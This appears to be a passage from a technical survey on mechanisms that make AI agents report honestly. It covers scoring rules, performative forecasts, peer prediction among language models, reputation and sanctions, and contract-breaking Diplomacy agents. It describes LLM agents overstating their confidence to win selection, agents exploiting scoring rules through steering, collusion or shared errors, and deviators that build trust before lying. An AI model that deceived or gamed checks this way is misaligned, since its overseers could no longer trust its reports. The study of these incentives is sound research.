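Zhou and colleagues tested the incentives on 200 web-search queries. Six agents (four small Qwen models and two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed for two places on each query. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution and initial confidence, treating that confidence as the agent's belief. They then described the rewards and asked for a final report.

In some tests, a calculator showed the agent the expected reward for each possible report without marking the best one. In the table, an agent counts as eligible to cross the cutoff if its initial confidence was too low for selection.

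| Reward | Calculator | Average gap between report and belief | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Selection matched the agents' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | No | 0.185 | 0% | not given |
| Selection only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | not given |
| Plain Brier | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | not given |
| Plain Brier | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier with repayment | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
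| Full mechanism | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The reward for selection raised stated confidence by an average of 0.218 compared with asking again without a reward. Adding a plain Brier score cut the rise to 0.070, but about half the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. More of them crossed it when they had the calculator, which suggests that without it they had overlooked lies that would have increased their reward.

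Most of the improvement came from repaying the benefit. Boutilier's simpler rule kept reports closer to beliefs than the full mechanism did and led to the right selection more often, by 7 percentage points. Agents also chose a report with the highest expected reward more often under the simpler rule, 93.7% of the time compared with 86.7%. The full mechanism had fewer crossings and a slightly lower Brier penalty, 0.403 compared with 0.412. The lower penalty is little evidence of honesty, though. The agents' beliefs themselves had a penalty of 0.414, when stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and reports could score better than those beliefs only by departing from them.

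All of these agents were prompted rather than trained on the rewards. With the calculator, honesty had the highest number in the list under both compensated rules, so the test mainly shows that the models usually choose the highest number. Training would also have to work with noisy payments. When the platform audited each contribution with probability 0.1, the variance of the payments was about 15 times as high as under full auditing, and on more than half the queries the platform audited nobody.

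The evidence for the full mechanism comes from simulations in which a program chose each agent's report. With exact calculations, every report was honest under both rules. When the researchers added random errors to the calculated rewards, reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2% under the full one. When the platform misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the selection was still right in about 15% of cases under the simpler rule and 46.5% under the full one.

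The two-agent case shows why. With a weight of 1, if A falls short of the place by a gap g, lying to get it reduces A's payoff by g² under the simpler rule and g + g² under the full mechanism. A benefit of 0.05 that A does not repay therefore makes lying worthwhile for gaps up to 0.22 under the simpler rule, but only up to 0.05 under the full mechanism. Under random errors, Zhou and colleagues could get similar protection from the simpler rule by raising its weight to 8, but this made the score payments eight times as large.

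### Forecasts that change what they predict

A report to the platform affects who gets a place but not whether a contribution is good, whereas a public forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI gives a high probability, readers withdraw their money and a run becomes more likely. An honest forecast must therefore be a fixed point, a probability that is still right after people have read it.

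Suppose that a forecast of q makes the probability of a run

P = 0.2 + 0.5q

The only fixed point is 0.4. The forecaster's expected Brier penalty is

(q − P)² + P(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.1q

The term P(1 − P) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, this one can change it, because its announcement affects the probability of a run. An honest forecast of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.24. After a forecast of 0, the true probability is 0.2 and the penalty is also 0.2, so the forecaster does best by announcing that there is no chance of a run.

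Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way for some forms of influence, and that under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also show that with two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the stated and true probabilities is at most the strength of the influence (0.5 in the bank example) times the distance between the forecast and 0.5. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average straight-line distance between the stated and true sets of probabilities was 0.10.

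When there are two outcomes and the report has limited influence on which one occurs, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But any such rule must penalize the same misstatement far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a minimum that grows with the report's influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier built a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation in a narrower model with two outcomes.

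Changing how the forecaster learns is more promising. The training program can hold the outcome's probability fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then let the world respond to the new forecast, and repeat. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 and settles at 0.4. Like a path-specific objective, this method ignores what the forecaster could gain by influencing its readers. Ordinary training on past data does too, because a forecast can't change the past. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the incentive to influence readers could still arise if a model searches for high-scoring forecasts, or if developers keep the models that score best after deployment.

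An honest forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated adjustment would move any starting forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any above 0.6 to 0.9, so an arbitrary choice of starting forecast could determine whether the bank survives.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because people act on it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. If the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing and cases rise. The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting what will happen under each policy, which here means many cases without distancing and few with it. These predictions stay correct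 whatever the government does, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the choice of policy.

### When only one action is tried

Predictions of this kind again leave some claims untested, because the designer sees only the outcome of the chosen action. Suppose a listener will visit one of two sites, which are good with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and picks the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sends the listener to the first site and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first site a probability of 0.2 and reports the second honestly, the listener visits the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody checks the false forecast, because the listener never visits the first site. The forecaster has no stake in either site and lies only to steer the listener towards the more predictable one.

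The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that when the listener always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this. The table shows how several proposed rewards change the forecaster's choice. Higher numbers are better for the forecaster.

| Reward | Honest forecasts | Says 0.2 for the better site |
|---|---|---|
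| Brier, listener always takes the better-looking site | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Brier, listener takes the other site 10% of the time | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| The same, divided by the chance of the visit | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| 1 for a good site, plus 0.2 × Brier | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Brier minus that of an honest rival, listener believes the higher forecast | 0 | −0.09 |

Randomising the choice works only if the designer divides the score by the probability of the action taken, for the same reason as with audits. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a listener can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. Decision markets use this idea to combine forecasts from many traders. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact probabilities if they trust that none is zero. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent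 Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same scoring to agents that learn. Hudson objects that people can't credibly promise to take a terrible action occasionally, and that rare actions supply very little training data.

Rewarding the forecaster for how well the decision turns out makes it share the listener's interests, so it recommends the best action. But many different forecasts lead to the same action and earn the same reward, so the forecast itself need not be honest. Boeken and colleagues restore honesty about the chosen action by adding a proper score small enough that it can never outweigh the difference between two actions. The 0.2 in the table is small enough because the two sites' chances differ by 0.25. The designer has to know what the listener values and roughly how much the actions differ in value.

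Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for predictability. If many cases follow the same forecast, the designer can compare the stated probability with the observed frequency and subtract an estimate of the part of the gap due to chance:

estimated error = (frequency − forecast)² − frequency × (1 − frequency) / (number of cases − 1)

On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The bank's forecaster would then lose 0.04 by announcing 0 and lose nothing by announcing 0.4. With the two sites, the lie and the truth would both have an average error of zero, so the forecaster would have no reason to steer the listener, but also no reason to be honest about the site nobody visits.

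Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete, with each earning its own proper score minus the average of its rivals' scores. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the listener to an action with a predictable outcome, because that raises every forecaster's score equally. If two forecasters both understate how good the better action is, either can correct its forecast, lead the listener to choose that action, and outscore the other. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the listener takes the best action and gets a truthful forecast of its outcome. He also proves that no other scoring method that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike can achieve this. Both proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

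Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Hudson trained the forecasters, though only in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let them benefit from influencing which action was chosen. Forecasters trained on their own score learned to influence the choice, and their forecasts across all actions improved early on but then became less accurate. Forecasters trained to beat a rival did not learn to influence the choice. Competitive training also removed this behavior from forecasters that had already learned it. When the rival forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster and more completely than training that only stopped rewarding influence.

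### Reports that sway their own marker

All these remedies assume that the report does not influence whoever marks the outcome. That may not hold when the marker is a language model that has read the report. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a simple example. Suppose a site is equally likely to be good or bad, and reporting a 0.7 probability that it is good, instead of 0.5, makes the marker 70% likely to judge it good. Exaggerating then lowers the expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.21, even though the scoring rule is proper.

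Della Penna proves that an adviser stays honest if

margin for honesty > gain from the decision + 2 × range of the score × leakage

The margin is how much the adviser would lose by telling its best lie if the marker were independent. The leakage is the largest difference in the probability of any verdict between the real marker and an independent one. Scaling up every reward increases the margin, which can outweigh the adviser's interest in the decision, but it increases the gain from swaying the marker by the same factor. The designer therefore has to reduce the leakage, for example by marking each report against hidden tests, later audits or what other agents say.

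## Scoring reports against other agents' reports

Sometimes there is no outcome to score a report against. Nobody may ever inspect the site, or the question may be a matter of judgement, such as whether an essay is well argued. If several agents have examined the same thing, the designer can still compare their reports with one another.

### Why agreement is the wrong thing to reward

The simplest approach is to reward agents for agreeing. Suppose two scouts inspect every site separately, each with an instrument that reads "good" at 60% of good sites and 10% of bad ones. The instruments' errors are independent. As before, 30% of sites are good, so each instrument reads "good" at 25% of sites.

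After a "good" reading, a scout should believe the site has a 72% chance of being good, which makes a visit worthwhile. But the instruments miss many good sites, so the scout should also expect a 54% chance that the other scout has a "bad" reading. A scout rewarded for agreement therefore does better to report "bad", and the listener doesn't learn that the site is probably good.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. If the site rewarded her for agreeing with that buyer, she would hide what happened.

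Researchers nonetheless train language models on agreement because it requires no answer key. The model answers a question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong more often on harder questions. Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the usual course of such training. Reasoning improves at first, but accuracy later falls while the reward climbs to its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. In Ding's simulations, models that started out confident avoided this collapse.

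### Turning a report into a forecast

In Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, the designer uses a scout's report to forecast the other scout's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule instead of rewarding reports that match.

The probability that both instruments read "good" at the same site is

0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.115

Dividing by 0.25, the probability of one "good" reading, gives 0.46. A scout that says "good" is therefore forecasting a 0.46 probability that the other will say "good". The same calculation for a "bad" reading gives 0.18. The table shows the expected Brier penalty when the other scout is honest.

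| Scout's reading | Penalty if it says "good" | Penalty if it says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| "Bad" | 0.226 | 0.148 |

Honesty gives the lower penalty in both rows, even though a scout with a "good" reading expects the other to disagree. An honest report makes the designer's forecast equal to the scout's own belief, which minimizes the expected penalty under a proper score. Honesty lowers the penalty by (0.46 − 0.18)², or about 0.078. This advantage would disappear if both readings implied the same forecast, so the method requires each scout's reading to carry some information about the other's.

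Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one.

| What both scouts do | Average penalty for each |
|---|---|
| Report their readings | 0.173 |
| Always say "bad" | 0.032 |
| Always say "good" | 0.292 |

Neither scout can gain by changing its behaviour alone in any of these rows, and the scouts do best when they always say "bad". Scaling up the scores, as Miller and colleagues suggest for raters with conflicts of interest, makes this worse. Suppose a false "good" brings a scout a visit worth 1. The designer must then multiply the scores by about 13 to outweigh that gain. At that weight, honest scouts lose about 2.2 per site in penalties and get visits at no more than 39% of sites, while scouts that always say "bad" lose 0.4 and get no visits. Even scouts that want visits would be better off agreeing never to recommend a site.

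The designer also has to know how often sites are good and how accurate the instruments are, and the scouts have to share those beliefs. Miller and colleagues propose estimating these figures from past ratings. They would also let raters report private information, because a rater who has some may otherwise distort her rating to correct the forecast.

### Making truth pay more than empty agreement

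*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) keeps the original method but uses a scoring rule that gives honesty a higher expected payoff than any other equilibrium. The method still relies on known probabilities.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by asking each respondent for two things, an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted:

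information score = log (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose many scouts with the instruments above inspect one site. If the site is good, 60% of honest scouts say "good", but their average prediction was only about 32%, so "good" scores 0.64. If the site is bad, 10% say "good" against a prediction of 20%, so "good" scores −0.68. A scout with a "good" reading can expect 0.27 from saying "good" and −0.30 from saying "bad", even though it still thinks most others will say "bad". Honest scouts average about 0.10 on this score, while a group that always gives the same answer, and predicts that it will, gets 0. The guarantee holds only for a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs, but the designer doesn't need to know those beliefs.

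Other designs use several tasks. A simple version adds 1 to a scout's score when its report matches the other scout's report on the same site, and subtracts 1 when it matches the other scout's report on a different site. After a "good" reading, saying "good" earns 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21 on average, and saying "bad" loses 0.21. Two honest scouts average 0.105 each. Two scouts that always say "bad" match on every site, so the added and subtracted points cancel and each scores 0.

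Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach for yes-or-no reports in 2013. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended it to reports with more than two possible values, and proved that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty and that reports made without looking at the site score strictly lower. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the designer has to know which pairs of readings tend to occur together, but not how often. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) states that the tasks must also be alike and that each agent must use the same strategy on all of them.

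Kong and Schoenebeck generalised the idea by paying each agent the mutual information between its reports and another agent's. An agent can't increase this by distorting what it saw, because distortion only loses information. However, no finite number of tasks gives an exactly unbiased estimate of ordinary mutual information, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) replaces it with a determinant, which for two possible words is

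P(both "good") × P(both "bad") − P("good", "bad") × P("bad", "good")

For the honest scouts, the determinant is 0.115 × 0.615 − 0.135² = 0.0525. It is zero if the reports are unrelated, and it halves if one scout calls half its "good" readings "bad". The designer computes a determinant for each of two batches of sites and pays the product. This works with as few as four sites, and honesty maximises a scout's expected payment whatever the other scout does. But a scout that always reports the opposite of its reading earns just as much, because this changes the sign of both determinants and leaves their product the same.

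### Truthful Self-Play

Ohsawa (2023), in *Truthful Self-Play*, brought peer prediction to agents that learn to communicate by playing with copies of themselves. The agents can't observe the full state of the game, so the training program scores each message by how well it predicts what another agent does:

score = log (probability of the other agent's action, given this message alone)

The program gets this probability from the network that all the agents share. It subtracts the average score from each agent's score so that the extra rewards add up to zero over the group. Ohsawa calls them imaginary rewards and stores them as the imaginary part of a complex number, with the game's reward as the real part. Each training step tries to increase the real reward plus β times the imaginary one.

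Ohsawa's theorem states that training reaches the highest possible total reward if β is larger than the most real reward an agent can gain per unit of imaginary reward it gives up. In other words, the penalty for lying must exceed the gain from it. Ohsawa also assumes that the game treats all agents alike and that honest messages together reveal everything relevant about the state.

The proof also assumes, more importantly for the scout, that the other agent acts as it would if it had the speaker's true observation. That is plausible when the other agent has its own evidence, but the scout's listener knows only what the scout tells it. It visits after "good" and stays away after "bad", whether or not the message is true. Each message therefore predicts the listener's action perfectly, and the score gives the scout no reason to be honest.

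Ohsawa tested the method in three kinds of game. In predator-prey, agents with limited vision search a grid, lose a little reward each step and share a prize when they reach the prey, so each has a reason to hide its location. In traffic junction, cars with limited vision lose reward for delays and collisions. In the two StarCraft tasks, ten medics conduct a search or ten marines fight three stronger enemies. The table shows average losses over three runs, plus or minus the standard deviation, for IC3Net, a network that can choose when to send messages.

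| Game | Ordinary self-play | Truthful Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 3 agents | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Predator-prey, 5 agents | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Traffic, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
| Traffic, 10 cars | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 12.8 ± 2.5 |
| Traffic, 20 cars | 216 ± 132 | 133 ± 18 |
| StarCraft search | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft battle | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

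Truthful Self-Play had the lowest average loss in every game. It beat CommNet, an older communicating network that did better than IC3Net in StarCraft (losses of 1.59 and 3.20). In the first five games, it also beat LSTM, a standard network with memory. But the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in the smallest predator-prey game.

There is less evidence about honesty itself. Ohsawa measured how often messages matched what the agents had observed, but reported the result only for three-agent predator-prey, where the method made matches more frequent. The baselines in the table were trained on the game's reward alone. An influence reward, or any other extra reward for useful messages, might therefore produce some of the same improvement.

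### Language models that judge one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant method to language models. One model answers questions, and three others judge each answer right or wrong. The method scores each judge's reports against the other judges' reports. The program then uses the score to adjust that judge's probabilities of saying "right" or "wrong", without changing any model's weights. Finally, the judges decide by majority vote whether each answer is right.

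All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The baselines also combined several models by majority vote.

| Test | Best baseline | Best single judge beforehand | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

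The gains over the baselines reach 9 to 11 percentage points on two tests, but part of this comes from weak judges catching up with a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, two judges rose from below 60% to 86%, while the best rose only from 83% to 85%. The GPQA result is below the 25% that guessing would give. Chen and colleagues didn't test the same three judges with a plain reward for agreement, so it's unknown how much the determinant contributes.

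Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score written answers instead of verdicts. A separate model, the expert, reads one participant's answer and predicts another's:

score = log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

The first participant gets a higher reward if its answer helps the expert predict the second participant's answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if everyone has the same prior beliefs. Without that assumption, honesty is still nearly an equilibrium if the participants and experts are numerous and varied enough.

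To test this in training, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

Peer prediction often works better when the participants are much stronger than the expert. It still detected deception by models more than 100 times the expert's size, while direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone relies heavily on an informant, so a misleading informant does far more damage to that juror's predictions than to those of a juror who needs little help, and scores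 much lower as a result.

A participant that is stronger than the others can also score well. It can often anticipate their mistakes, so its answer helps the expert predict their answers. A weak participant's answer reveals little about a stronger one's. In tests with Llama models of three sizes, the larger ones tended to score higher.

The pattern is not reliable enough to use without checking. When the participants were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, the honest one outscored its deceptive copy on 77% of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one. In another test, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in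 the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Prelec's method as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. The 64 responses that SmolLM3-3B wrote to each true-or-false question served as the group of respondents. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. With training on the correct answers instead, the share of changed answers was 5% and accuracy was 97%.

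The result did not generalise well, as three of the five models tested showed no significant change on these questions. The theory also did not predict which rewards would work. A variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty did not reduce sycophancy, while rewarding only accurate predictions worked nearly as well as the full score, which Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to every question.

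The version they used weights the two scores equally, so the rewards in a group add up to zero whatever its members say. Honest groups therefore earn no more in total than unanimous ones. Once all 64 responses are identical, they all score the same, and training doesn't move the model away from the shared answer.

### Shared errors and collusion

These methods reward agents for having information in common, wherever it comes from. The next table applies the simple two-site payment to different pairs of scouts. The scouts in the last pair ignore their instruments and say "good" at every site with a road. Half the sites have a road, and roads are unrelated to site quality.

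| What the two scouts do | True reports | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report independent readings | 81% | 0.105 |
| Always say "bad" | 70% | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of their readings | 19% | 0.105 |
| Report readings from instruments that make identical errors | 81% | 0.375 |
| Say "good" wherever there is a road | 50% | 0.5 |

Scouts with identical errors earn more than three times as much as scouts with independent errors, though their reports are no more accurate. The payment can also discourage a scout from correcting an error. Suppose one scout learns exactly which sites are good while the other keeps using its instrument. Reporting the truth would raise the first scout's payment from 0.105 to 0.21 if their errors had been independent, but lower it from 0.375 to 0.21 if their errors had been identical. In the second case, the scout would do better to keep reporting what the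 faulty instrument shows.

Language models are closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. One pair, a model and a version of it adapted for images, agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make their errors less independent.

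In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen and colleagues assume that their judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and justify this by running the models separately, but that doesn't remove misconceptions the models learned from similar training data.

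The theorems guarantee at most that a model is truthful to its beliefs, and a model that sincerely reports a shared misconception meets that standard. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their method elicits the model's own belief, not the correct answer. A designer who wants correct reports needs judges that make different mistakes, and can't confirm from the reports alone that they do.

The road rule shows how agents can exploit the payment. Neither scout gains by abandoning the rule alone, because a report based on its instrument would be unrelated to the other scout's report and would earn nothing on average. The theorems exclude this by assuming that each agent bases its report only on its own reading. But language models all see the wording of the question, so a shared habit, such as accepting any claim that cites a source, could coordinate their reports as the road does for the scouts.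 This can happen without communication or any intent to collude, because training can reinforce any habit the models already share.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four in which one, two or three participants were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants generally still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three. A participant usually gained by switching to honesty while the others stayed as they were. This is encouraging, but training can change all the participants together, especially if they are copies of one model. The paper's theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone.

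## Reputation and sanctions in repeated interaction

Peer prediction needs several agents with evidence about the same fact. A listener with only one sender can still discourage lies if the two will interact again, because it can stop believing a sender that has misled it. The sender then loses the benefits that honest reports would have brought. This requires no fines or scores, but it works only if those future benefits matter more to the sender than what it could gain by lying now.

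### When future trust deters a lie

Suppose the scout and the listener go through one site after another. The listener visits whenever the scout says "good", sees what the site is like, and permanently ignores the scout after the first false report. The threat to ignore the scout is credible because it leads to the babbling equilibrium, where the listener does best to stay away.

The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a reward of 1 at the next site. It can represent impatience or the probability that there will be a next site, and reinforcement-learning programs use the same number to weight later rewards. An honest scout averages 0.3 per site, so keeping the listener's trust is worth

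future trust = 0.3δ + 0.3δ² + 0.3δ³ + … = 0.3δ / (1 − δ)

A lie at a bad site earns 1 immediately and forfeits all of this. Honesty is at least as good when

0.3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 10/13, or about 0.77. If δ is the probability of another site, the scout stays honest when it can expect at least three and a third more sites on average.

Losing trust deters lying in the same way as a penalty after an audit, except that the designer can't choose the size of the loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trust is worth 2.7 to the scout. If a single visit were worth 3, the scout would lie to get it, however long it had been honest.

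The listener may also fail to notice some lies, for example when a site's faults take years to appear. The scout's expected loss from lying is then the value of future trust multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the scout has to be more patient to stay honest.

| Share of lies the listener discovers | Discount factor needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.97 |
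| 1% | 0.997 |

A listener that never forgives also punishes honest mistakes. A scout whose instrument is right 80% of the time sincerely reports a bad site as good at 14% of all sites. Such a listener would stop believing this scout after about seven sites on average, and would lose a source that was still worth 0.1 per site.

The listener can instead ignore the scout for a limited time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a perfect instrument, ignoring the scout for five sites after each false "good" is enough to deter lies. With the faulty instrument, the suspension must last eight sites, partly because honest mistakes also lead to suspensions, which makes the listener's trust less valuable to the scout.

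All of this assumes that the scout can't escape its record. If listeners trust newcomers immediately, a scout that can return under a new name loses nothing by lying. Listeners can restore the deterrent by ignoring every newcomer for the first five sites, but then they ignore honest newcomers too. A registration fee is less wasteful. A scout that lies and registers again at the next site pays the fee one site later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the fee must be at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, to deter this. An honest newcomer would still pay it, because the listener's trust is worth 3 to a new scout.

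### Building trust in order to spend it

If the scout and listener both know which site is last, the threat of losing trust doesn't deter the scout from lying at any site. At the last site, the scout has no future trust to lose, so it says "good" whatever it finds, and the listener ignores it. Because the listener will ignore the last report anyway, the scout also has nothing to lose by lying at the site before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier site.

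This argument depends on the listener knowing what the scout wants. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even one with bad motives may gain by being reliable for a time. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can last without binding contracts, and also describes when a speaker benefits from exploiting its reputation to deceive the listener.

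Suppose there are ten sites and the discount factor is 0.9. Two-thirds of scouts are honest whatever they stand to gain, the rest care only about visits, and the listener can't tell them apart. A self-interested scout then does best to report honestly at the first eight sites. If the eighth is bad, lying would earn 1, but telling the truth preserves trust worth 1.14. At the ninth site, that trust is worth only 0.9, so the scout says "good" whatever it finds. It does the same at the tenth if the listener still believes it.

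The listener can foresee this and still does best to visit, because enough "good" reports at the ninth site come from honest scouts to give the site a 56% chance of being good. If fewer than four in seven scouts were honest, that chance would fall below one half and this arrangement would no longer work.

The two kinds of scout have identical records at the first eight sites. A designer who tested a scout only at those sites would find no lies and would learn nothing about what it would do at the ninth. Honesty has benefited the scout so far, but a scout waiting for a better opportunity to lie would have the same record.

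### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then all move at once. They need one another's help to advance, but the rules don't make them keep their agreements. Their messages are mostly promises about their own moves, unlike the scout's reports of a fact it can't change.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Diplomacy programs two ways to make agreements about the coming turn. In the simpler one, two agents could agree to peace, which meant not attacking each other's units or territory. In the other, an agent could propose an exact set of moves for both sides. Each agent then chose one of the proposals that involved it, and two agents had an agreement only if they chose the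 same one.

The agents evaluated a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. For the detailed contracts, they used the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal and picks the contract with the highest product. This favours contracts that the other side has a reason to accept.

Kramár and colleagues first matched agents that always kept their contracts against agents that could not communicate. They then introduced two kinds of contract-breaker. The Simple Deviator agrees to contracts and then chooses its moves as if it had not. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it when its best move outside the contract has a higher expected payoff than its best move within it.

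They also programmed two defences. The Binary Negotiator makes no more deals with an agent that has broken a contract with it. The Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make that agent lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses the move with the highest

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 30% chance and the deviator with 20%, while another would leave them with 28% and 10%. The scores are 0.10 and 0.18, so the agent gives up two percentage points of its own chance to take ten from the deviator.

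Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games for each mix of agents in the table's first two rows and more than 40,000 for each version of the deviator in the last row.

| Agents | Opponents | How often the agents won, relative to the opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-keepers | Silent agents | Up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts, up to 2.49 times with exact moves |
| Conditional Deviators | Contract-keepers | Two to three times as often |
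| Conditional Deviators | Binary Negotiators | Sometimes more often, but by a much smaller margin |
| Conditional Deviators | Sanctioning Agents | Less often when most players were Sanctioning Agents |
| One Learned Deviator | Six Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% more often with peace contracts, 1.0% with exact moves |

Refusing to deal is a weak sanction because a deviator loses only the value of later agreements. The scout would lose everything if the listener stopped believing it, but a Diplomacy player can still move its units and negotiate with others. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) call shunning a mild reaction in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the work.

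### A deviator that learns when to cheat

The Conditional Deviator breaks a contract whenever it expects even a slight gain, so it provokes sanctions early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built the Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a threshold and a measure of the other players' ability to retaliate is below another threshold. After that it behaves like the Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the pair with the highest win rate.

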